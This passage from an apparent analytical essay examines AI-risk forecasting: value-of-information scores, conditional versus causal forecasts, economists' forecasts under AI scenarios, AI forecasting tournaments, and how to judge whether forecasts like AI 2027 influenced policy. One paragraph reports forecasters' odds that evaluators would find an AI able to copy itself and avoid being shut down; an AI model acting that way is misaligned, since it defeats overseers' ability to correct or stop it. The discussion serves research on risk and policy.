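McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information" too, but it measures how much a person expects to change their mind, whatever they then decide. Let *u* be someone's present probability of extinction and *c* the chance that the event happens. Let *u*₁ be their probability of extinction if it happens and *u*₀ their probability if it doesn't. The score is

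[*c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*)] / *H*(*u*),

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) measures the distance between two beliefs, and *H*(*u*) = −*u* ln *u* − (1 − *u*) ln(1 − *u*) measures the present uncertainty. The result is the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the person expects the answer to remove.

For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance to an event that would raise this to 10%. These numbers imply that the chance of extinction falls to about 0.05% if the event does not happen. The question of whether the event will happen scores 25%, which is high for an event this unlikely.

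The table gives the superforecasters' average answers for five questions. The last two come from forecasting platforms.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Multiplies extinction risk by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts judge the world's response ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI stops many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
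| Experts think that germs able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

On average, FRI's questions for 2030 scored nine times higher than popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025). Its questions for 2050 to 2070 scored 11 times higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. Harm from AI made up 20% of the question topics from the interviews, compared with 7% on the platforms.

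The comparison favours FRI's method because the team shortlisted its own questions partly for the high ratings the same eight people had given them, whereas it chose the platform questions for their popularity. The scores also depend heavily on individuals. The 25% in the example is one superforecaster's score for the second question in the table, and it accounts for most of that question's average. The other seven superforecasters' answers score only about 0.5% on average.

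The shortlist may also have missed many questions that the experts would have found informative. FRI had asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to help choose it on their behalf. FRI added one question picked at random from those that had scored badly, about AI systems buying goods and services without human involvement, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

People may not change their minds as they predict, either. Before any of the questions had resolved, two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up survey had raised their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through combinations of events. They plan to check whether people's updates match their predictions once the questions begin to resolve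 in 2030.

Even a question that reliably changes beliefs may have no value for a decision. The experts gave extinction a 17% chance on average, and the second event in the table would raise that to 32%. A government that would take every available precaution at 1% would do the same at either probability. But if it shared the view of the superforecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10%, the same event would change its policy. Researchers choosing questions for a government should therefore ask officials at what probability they would act differently, then look for events that could move the officials' estimate past that point.

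### Conditional and causal forecasts

An event can be evidence of danger or safety without causing it. FRI asked forecasters how likely extinction would be if, by 2070, no AI system were both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions. Under that condition, the experts thought extinction about 1.5 times as likely, but the superforecasters lowered their estimates by a fifth on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. That inference is sensible, but it gives a government no reason to ban alignment research.

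People can easily make the same mistake when they ask "what if this law passes?", because a law's passage is also evidence about the world in which it passed. A conditional forecast includes that evidence, while a causal forecast estimates only what the law changes.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with a question asked in 2025 about whether the US economy would be bad in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. A bad economy in 2026 could help the Democrats win and also last into 2027. A good forecaster might therefore expect a worse economy after a Democratic victory even if they think the Democrats' policies will have no effect on it.

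One remedy for this distortion is to forecast the risk separately for each state of the common cause. In the earlier example of a law that halves the risk from AI, the conditional forecasts were 27% with the law and 14% without it. The common cause was how dangerous AI is. Without the law, the risk was 60% if AI was dangerous and 4% if it was fairly safe, and the two cases were equally likely. Averaging them gives a causal forecast of 32% without the law, and halving that gives 16% with it.

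This works only if forecasters think of every important common cause. Ten such factors, each with two possible values, make 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast carefully. Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI system could forecast them all for a little more money, and that at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

Another remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a lottery decides whether the law passes. The law's passage would then not be evidence about the danger. This makes the forecast more useful but no easier to check, because nobody could score the answers unless a government actually held the lottery.

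### Forecasts of the economy under three rates of AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) covers both conditional outcomes and the causal effects of policies. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The team later removed some of them for not meeting its criteria. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region corrects for some of this, but economists willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI may still have unusual views about it.

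Participants gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. These scenarios closely resemble those in LEAP's first wave. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, so employers might adopt it much later.

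Participants then forecast the US economy overall and in each scenario. These are the economists' median forecasts for around 2050.

| Measure | Recent value | Overall forecast | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Share of output going to workers | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

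In the rapid scenario, the AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% by then. No group expected growth close to the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to measurably affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

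The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the share of adults who would be working or looking for work in 2050 under the rapid scenario. The middle 80% of the combined distribution ran from 45% to 65%. A finance ministry that prepared only for the median of 55% would have no plan for a future in which tens of millions more people leave the workforce.

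Karger and colleagues found that most of the economists' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

A rough calculation with the medians shows how this can happen. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and would bring 3.5% growth, an overall forecast of 2.5% implies growth of about 2.3% in the other scenarios. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise the overall forecast by only 0.16 percentage points. Keeping the chance at 14% but replacing the economists' 3.5% with the AI specialists' 5.3% would raise it by 0.25 points. Evidence about how businesses use AI may therefore be more useful to officials planning a budget than another forecast of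 benchmark scores.

The finding depends on the economists all imagining the same rapid scenario. If one pictures robots in every factory and another pictures a few impressive prototypes, they will seem to disagree about economics when they disagree about AI. Their written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios similarly, but many struggled to keep their answers consistent. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists gave overall and rapid-scenario forecasts that no forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios could reconcile.

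The scenario forecasts are also conditional, and don't estimate what faster AI progress would cause. The economists expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050 after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues calculate that the gap is about 10 million jobs, but they warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways. For example, a government that regulates business lightly might get faster AI progress and give workers less protection.

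Participants estimated the causal effect of each of six possible policies on its own, ignoring the political and other conditions under which a government might adopt it.

- The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work by two percentage points in 2030, both overall and in the rapid scenario. It had the support of 37% of economists and 48% of the public.
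- The median economist expected retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year to raise that share by half a point and annual growth by 0.1 points. Of the economists, 72% supported the grants.
- Economists expected a federal job guarantee to increase that share more than any other policy, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public.
- The median economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or on the share of adults working or looking for work, yet 62% of economists supported it.

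These economists cared about more than the two outcomes they forecast, so a better forecast of growth might not change which policies they support. They forecast each policy's effects both overall and in the rapid scenario but reported their support only once, so the survey can't show whether support for any policy depends on the speed of AI progress. Asking whether participants would support each policy in the rapid scenario would show where a forecast of AI progress could change a decision.

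### AI systems as cheap forecasters

Forecasts like these are expensive. At $100 an hour, each expert's eight hours cost about $800, and Astral Codex Ten says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI systems are much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. When forecasts cost almost nothing, even small values of information are worth having, provided the forecasts are good.

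AI systems have performed impressively on short questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The difference in accuracy between the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often need more judgement than those generated from data series.

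Good Judgment objects that anyone could use a database to answer some of these market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, and cites FRI's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying would matter to officials who ask an AI about the effect of their ministry's planned policy, because there will rarely be a market price to copy.

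AI systems have also done well in direct competition. On 5 September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. But a single cup has about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Preseen's system came third in the spring and missed the top five in the summer.

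FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, compares the best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027, which now looks cautious if anything.

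The small gap does not prove that the two teams are equally good. In the spring, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval that ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the AI systems. Accuracy also depends heavily on which AI system is used. In the summer, professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. An official who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record may get much worse forecasts than the headlines suggest.

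These results come from questions that resolve soon. The spring FutureEval tournament, for example, had 297 scored questions about events between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus. Many decisions about AI need forecasts that are conditional, that estimate the effect of a particular cause, or that concern events decades away, and there is much less evidence that AI systems can make those well.

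Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems did not seem to fully understand the concept of a conditional question. Experts at FRI expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test, but they think the systems are still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They also say that telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't work, because the AI raises all its estimates about AI without working through the consequences. An AI asked to fill in the economic survey's rapid scenario might make the same mistake.

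Causal forecasts are even harder to test, since nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. FRI is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game based on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play it many times to measure the effect. This lets them compare how well AI systems make ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Because the game is simpler than the real world, the results will be better evidence of how much accuracy drops between these kinds of question than of how accurately the systems would forecast the effects of a real law.

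Forecasts of distant events are hard to improve because they lack feedback. Hindustan Times reports that developers improve their forecasting systems by giving them old data, having them forecast events that have since happened, and adjusting the instructions. They can do this thousands of times for questions that resolve in a few months, but no question about AGI in 2050 has an answer yet. Distant events are also harder to forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what would not about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

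Researchers could learn more about long-range forecasting skill in general by training an AI only on text from before a certain year and asking it about the decades that followed. But AI may be an unusually hard subject to forecast. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, before the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among these forecasters' many underestimates of AI progress.

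Even a free forecast can leave its user worse off if she trusts it too much. Suppose the official who gives an attack an 8% chance consults an AI that gives 4% four times in five and 24% otherwise. Its answers are unrelated to the real risk, which is 8% in every case. If she trusted these forecasts, she would buy unnecessary defences a fifth of the time, and her expected cost would rise from 8 to 8.4. She could protect herself by first testing the AI on similar questions that resolve within months, but she has no such test for a forecast about 2050.

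## How to tell useful influence from attention

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050, but its supporters can already claim that it has done good. They usually point to attention, such as website visits, citations or a famous reader. For a forecast to have been useful, four things must be true:

1. People saw it.
2. It changed what they believed.
3. They acted differently because of it.
4. The action did good.

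Supporters of a forecast often assume that the action it prompts will help. Suppose a forecast leads a government to start a safety programme that has a 60% chance of preventing harm worth 10 and a 40% chance of causing harm worth 10, perhaps by speeding up a race with a rival. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, whereas a supporter who assumed success would count a gain of 10. If the two chances were reversed, each additional government that acted on the forecast would add to the expected harm.

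### The evidence each step needs

Visitor numbers and citations can show that people saw a forecast. To show that it changed beliefs, researchers need to know what the same people thought before and after reading it, and preferably what similar people thought who never read it. To show that it changed an action, they need evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as an earlier draft of a budget. To show that the action did good, they must compare its results with the likely results of not acting. That comparison is rarely possible yet for AI, so they may have to settle for an intermediate result, such as a new safety test that a government uses.

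Researchers can run experiments on thousands of mayors, but they can't do the same with a single institution such as the White House. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed around 2000, is one of the methods policy evaluators have developed for single cases. The evaluator writes down how the forecast was supposed to affect the decision and what else could explain that decision. She then gathers evidence on each step and each rival explanation, and looks for more where the account is weakest. This produces a reasoned judgement about whether the forecast contributed, but usually no estimate of how much.

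Process tracing helps an evaluator decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. She asks how likely she would be to find that evidence if the forecast had contributed to the decision, and how likely if it hadn't. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a forecast contributed to a new policy.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the forecast contributed | Chance if it did not | Her belief if she finds it | Her belief if she does not |
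|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy document cites the forecast | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| A dated draft shows officials changing their recommendation because of the forecast | 20% | 1% | **90%** | 26% |

The citation is weak evidence of influence, because officials often cite research to support decisions they have already made. A missing citation would be more informative. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a hoop test, which a claim must pass but which does little to prove it. The draft is a "smoking gun", a kind of evidence that is rarely found but very convincing.

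### The dispute over $100 million

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction-market site Manifold argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. FRI's chief executive replied that he shares many of the critic's concerns but is more positive about what forecasting has achieved and could achieve.

The critic's first premise is that donors have spent close to $100 million. The critic gives no full breakdown, but some large grants are public. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records $10.08 million over three years for FRI. Open Philanthropy gave FRI another $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, apparently LEAP. The critic's total also covers forecasting websites, software and investments in companies such as Manifold. These are so different that the failure of a website would be weak evidence about the value of an expert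 panel.

The critic's next premise is that so much money should have produced visible results by now. The critic compares forecasting with campaigns that have freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages, and with a malaria charity credited with saving about 200,000 lives. FRI's chief executive thinks it is fairer to compare FRI with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. He is right that the benefits of better information are harder to count than hens freed from cages. But he also says that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him, so the comparison does not show that either forecasting or think tanks are worth the money.

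A reader objected that FRI's defence rested mostly on its arguments about AI, so donors should compare its grants with other spending on AI safety. FRI broadly accepted this. That comparison is more useful to donors because their money could otherwise pay for technical research or policy work on the same problem.

The critic then claims that no such results exist. FRI's reply lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, the *New York Times* and *The Economist*. FRI also says it has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at US and British agencies. The citations show only that people saw the work. The advice would be much better evidence, but FRI says it has to keep most of the details confidential.

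The lack of public success stories is still some evidence against FRI. If each success had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 12% with 20 successes (0.9²⁰) and 59% with five. An outsider who has heard of no successes should therefore doubt that there have been many, but has little reason to rule out a few.

FRI has shown its confidential cases mainly to its funders. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting research results, suggested pooling such cases, making rough estimates of their effects and describing them privately to an outside observer. She also expects most organisations that show interest in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them. An independent evaluator would learn much more about the forecasts' influence from interviewing the officials and reading their drafts than from another list of citations.

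Even proof of influence would not show that FRI had done good. One reader thought its advice might have made AI companies' policies worse, because the XPT superforecasters gave such low chances of extinction. FRI answered that its work with companies has mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That is reasonable, but their agreement does not show that the resulting policies were good.

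Finally, the critic argues that donors who fund risky projects must stop funding the ones that fail, and suspects that forecasting still gets funded because its supporters enjoy it. FRI's chief executive replies that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers began only a few years ago, and that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Both points may be true, but donors could use them to justify funding forecasting indefinitely. They could instead agree now on what FRI should achieve by a certain date, for example improving three decisions, as judged by an independent evaluator.

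Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has closed its Forecasting Fund and is keeping the fund's web page as a record until the end of 2026. The fund had already closed when the critic wrote, so the closure was not a response to the criticism. The critic expects Coefficient Giving to keep making forecasting grants worth at least $5 million a year. The critic has shown that forecasting's supporters lack public evidence of its benefits, which is a good reason to demand such evidence but does not show that there are no benefits.

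### Better benchmarks for AI agents

FRI's chief executive describes one case that outsiders can check. On 10 November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for funding to build benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. He says that the XPT partly inspired this call, and that FRI heard it had played a role in how the call came about.

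Open Philanthropy had certainly seen the XPT when it wrote the call. It notes in a footnote that the most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected AI to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030, so scores on these tests were unlikely to settle the argument about risk.

In another footnote, Open Philanthropy cites the adversarial collaboration, in which both sides estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave 28.3% and the sceptics 1%. Such a finding would make the sceptics more concerned, so Open Philanthropy took this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds.

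It is less clear that the XPT changed what Open Philanthropy believed or did. The call gives several other reasons for new benchmarks, including GPT-4's surprising progress and the reliance of most existing tests on self-contained questions. Before the launch, Ajeya Cotra, who led the project, emailed a description of it to 47 experienced people in the field. She compared the project to METR's recent work and hoped it would convince people of short timelines, if those were correct, and help tie precautions to AI's abilities. The email did not mention the XPT.

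The footnotes are what we would expect to find if the XPT had influenced the call, but they don't prove that it did. A plan for the call written before Open Philanthropy saw the XPT results would help, because it would show what changed afterwards. Ezra Karger of FRI also commented on a draft, so FRI may have influenced the call through his advice as well as its forecasts. FRI also had an interest in the call, through which Open Philanthropy later gave it $100,000 to work on a benchmark for AI forecasting. FRI's account may still be true, but confirmation from Open Philanthropy's staff would be stronger evidence.

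Some evidence suggests that the call itself did good. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, a later call for proposals, reports that British and American government institutes used two benchmarks from the earlier call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But Claude already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so the benchmark was becoming too easy. Coefficient Giving does not say whether any result changed a company's decision to release a model.

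Better benchmarks can also help companies build more capable AI. Before the project started, Cotra asked the 47 people, whom she had chosen herself, about this danger. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the project was good or leaned that way, one leaned towards thinking it harmful, and four had no idea. Their answers were predictions of the project's likely effects. Someone later objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were also developing agents, including $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton.

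The XPT probably strengthened the case for the call, but nothing public shows that the call would have been different without it. It was useful here because it revealed what people disagreed about. Participants greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but this hardly mattered because Open Philanthropy's argument depended on the two groups giving similar answers.

### Emphasis and exaggeration

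A writer can draw attention to a risk by emphasising it or by exaggerating it, but only exaggerating means misstating what she believes. If she gives a catastrophe a 5% chance, she can honestly write a whole book about it, as long as she states the 5%. Publishing 40% instead would mislead her readers, even if she meant well.

Forecasters have good reason to emphasise unlikely disasters. A 5% chance of a billion deaths means 50 million expected deaths, and officials may overlook the danger if every report concentrates on the most likely future. People may also be too reluctant to warn. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25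 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they could not. In another, 500 AI researchers were more worried about being criticised for warning of an unlikely but severe risk from AI than for warning of a likely, moderate one.

Their fear is well founded. The studies found that people, including judges and lawyers, consider a warning less justified if the disaster doesn't happen. Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that this is a mistake, since a disaster with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen. Readers should instead ask how likely they now think the disaster is and whether that probability is high enough to justify precautions.

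This defence becomes weaker with each warning that doesn't come true. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to each of 20 independent disasters, and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no disasters was 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the true risk of each was only 0.5%, the chance was 90%. A reader who started out thinking the two sets of figures equally likely should now give the forecaster's a 28% chance of being right. The forecaster deserves less trust than before, but not the ridicule due to someone who had said all 20 disasters were certain.

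Emphasizing an unlikely disaster also has drawbacks. Readers of a vivid account may remember the disaster and forget that its probability was only 5%. An official who spends a year preparing for one unlikely future has less time to prepare for others. These are reasons to put the probability in the title or first paragraph, and to describe a more likely future alongside the alarming one.

A writer who believes 10% does better to publish that figure, and explain clearly why it is enough to justify action, than to exaggerate. The best argument for exaggeration is that audiences discount warnings. If readers halve every figure, publishing 20% leaves them believing 10%. But once readers notice the exaggeration, they will discount more heavily, and a colleague who honestly publishes 10% may leave them believing 2.5%. Readers who took the 20% literally would also overspend on precautions.

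### What false alarms cost

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

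The study measured casualties, so it doesn't show whether people stop taking shelter after hearing many false alarms, though that would be a natural explanation. Other researchers surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. If people don't notice how many warnings are false, then either false alarms must do their harm in some other way, or areas with many of them must differ in some way that the study's analysis didn't account for.

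In an experiment on warnings of freezing weather, participants earned virtual money by making good decisions. False alarms made them trust the warnings less and earn less. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that adding the probability of freezing to the forecast increased compliance and improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

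The percentages from the tornado study do not apply to AI forecasts. People in tornado areas hear many warnings, learn within an hour whether each was right, and can respond in the same way every time. Forecasts of AGI have deadlines years or decades away, people may dispute whether the event has happened, and the right response is unclear. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI warnings, because there is no series of similar ones.

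Failed warnings about AI would still plausibly reduce trust, and a White House adviser's reported anger when the AI 2027 team moved its dates later is consistent with this. Tornado warnings come from one weather service, but warnings about AI come from many unconnected people, and the public may not distinguish between them. A confident prediction that fails could therefore reduce trust in other forecasters too.

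The critic of forecasting grants expects this to happen with AI 2027 and thinks that people who work on AI safety will look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said he was also quite worried about this, though unsure how serious it would be. He expects many people to give him and his co-authors some credit if the events happen in 2030 instead of 2027. Campaigners against nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, since they have kept some public attention for decades without a nuclear war. The finding about probabilities is probably the most useful for AI, because it suggests that forecasters can keep people's trust without staying silent.

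### Judging a forecast before its outcome

A reader who can't wait for the outcome can still check seven things about how a forecaster behaves, though a forecaster who knows about them can fake each one.

The forecaster should state a purpose specific enough that the forecast could fail to achieve it. An organiser of the AI Digest surveys says they are meant to establish how fast AI is moving compared with people's expectations and to identify accurate forecasters, not to guide important decisions directly. The surveys could fail at either aim. A purpose such as "starting a conversation" is too vague, because any attention at all would achieve it.

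Readers also need to be able to tell apart what forecasters believe and what they want. *AI 2040* makes the difference clear, because its authors call it a recommendation. But a forecaster who never mentions a policy can still promote it through the choice of questions, for example by asking only about disasters that a favoured law might prevent.

A forecast should include explicit probabilities for defined events. Even so, a forecaster can give 40% to everything, then claim foresight when an event happens and caution when it doesn't. Asking for many forecasts and scoring all of them makes this harder.

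Early indicators are events that would show within a few years whether a forecast is on course. The forecaster should name them in advance and say how much each would change the forecast. The forecaster can easily cheat by choosing events that are almost certain to happen, or by naming fifty and later discussing only the ten that happened. A critic could help choose the events.

Forecasters who change their minds should say so publicly and keep their old figures visible. They can game this too, since someone who revises a forecast every week will always have a recent one that looks good. Scoring the forecast that stood on each day, not just the last one, removes that advantage.

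Forecasters should also show how much their results depend on disputed assumptions. In the AI 2027 timelines model, for example, one assumption about accelerating growth shortened the predicted time to a superhuman coder by years. A forecaster can look thorough by varying many unimportant assumptions while leaving the disputed ones fixed, so critics should choose which assumptions to test.

Finally, forecasters should correct people who misread them, including when the misreading makes their work look more important. A correction in a footnote months later is easy to make. A better sign is a letter to the newspaper or a correction placed where most readers first saw the mistake.

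A forecaster who fails several of these checks deserves less trust, but one who passes them all can still be wrong about AI. Even a careful forecast can lead to a bad policy.

### The AI Impacts surveys, LEAP and AI 2027

The table applies the four steps and the seven checks to three well-known forecasts. "Missing" means that there appears to be no public evidence.

| | AI Impacts surveys | LEAP | *AI 2027* |
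|---|---|---|---|
| People saw it | Yes: press coverage, citations by funders | Yes: press coverage | Yes: about a million visitors in weeks, including, it seems, Vance |
| It changed beliefs | **Missing** | **Missing** | Anecdotes only |
| It changed actions | **Missing** | **Missing**: FRI's confidential cases may include some | **Missing** for government policy |
| The action did good | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
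| Stated purpose | To report what AI researchers expect | To inform policymakers and find accurate forecasters | To predict as well as possible and reach a wide audience |
| Belief kept apart from advocacy | Largely | Largely | Partly: recommendations came later, in *AI 2040* |
| Explicit probabilities | Yes | Yes, with ranges | Few for events in the story |
| Early indicators | Dates for nearer milestones, with no rule for updating the HLMI date | Many short-range questions, but no published ranking of forecasters | Dated events, which so far the authors have graded themselves |
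| Public revisions | New rounds, one published 21 months late | The same people answer some questions again | Yes, in both directions |
| Disputed assumptions tested | Yes, through different wordings | Partly, through scenarios | Partly, largely thanks to critics |
| Misreadings corrected | An FAQ; effect on the press unknown | Yes, after outside criticism | Yes, but the main note came after seven months |

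All three do much better on the seven checks than on the evidence of benefit. The forecasts may have done little good, but nobody seems to have looked systematically for benefits. The organisations can improve their own conduct, but evidence of changed decisions depends on officials who have little reason to provide it.

A citation can also be based on a misunderstanding. Coefficient Giving's later call for proposals cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey as an example of disagreement between experts, because its forecasts for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations were 72 years apart. But the survey randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so the gap does not show that one camp of experts expects AI much sooner than another.

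AI 2027 is by far the most famous of the three, but it is still a long way from changing policy. Soon after publication, one admirer warned against overestimating its success. The admirer was impressed that the vice president had engaged with it, but wrote that it would make a real difference only if it led officials to change their actions or priorities. They advised the team to do less research and spend more time with the 100 to 1,000 most important people, learning about their political constraints and drafting laws or orders they could support.

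In a discussion on AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo says that the team's first priority is being correct, its second is explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience, and its third is perhaps reaching powerful groups. He thinks his skill is in prediction and that others will be better at advocacy. This is a sensible division of work if those others exist and understand the forecast. Leaving advocacy to them also protects the forecast, because a forecaster who needs a minister's support for a law has a reason to adjust the numbers.

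Attention can spread a belief that the forecasters do not hold. In the same discussion, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that they had only a year or two left. When Kokotajlo objected that the team had never been so confident, the reader replied that many others had made the same mistake and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page.

Forecasters could collect some of the missing evidence with little effort. Before briefing officials on its next results, FRI could ask them to write down what they believe and what they plan to recommend, then ask again a week later and once more after the decision. It could brief half the offices a few months later than the rest and compare the two groups. The officials could give their answers in confidence to an independent evaluator, who would publish only how many recommendations changed, in which direction and for what reasons.
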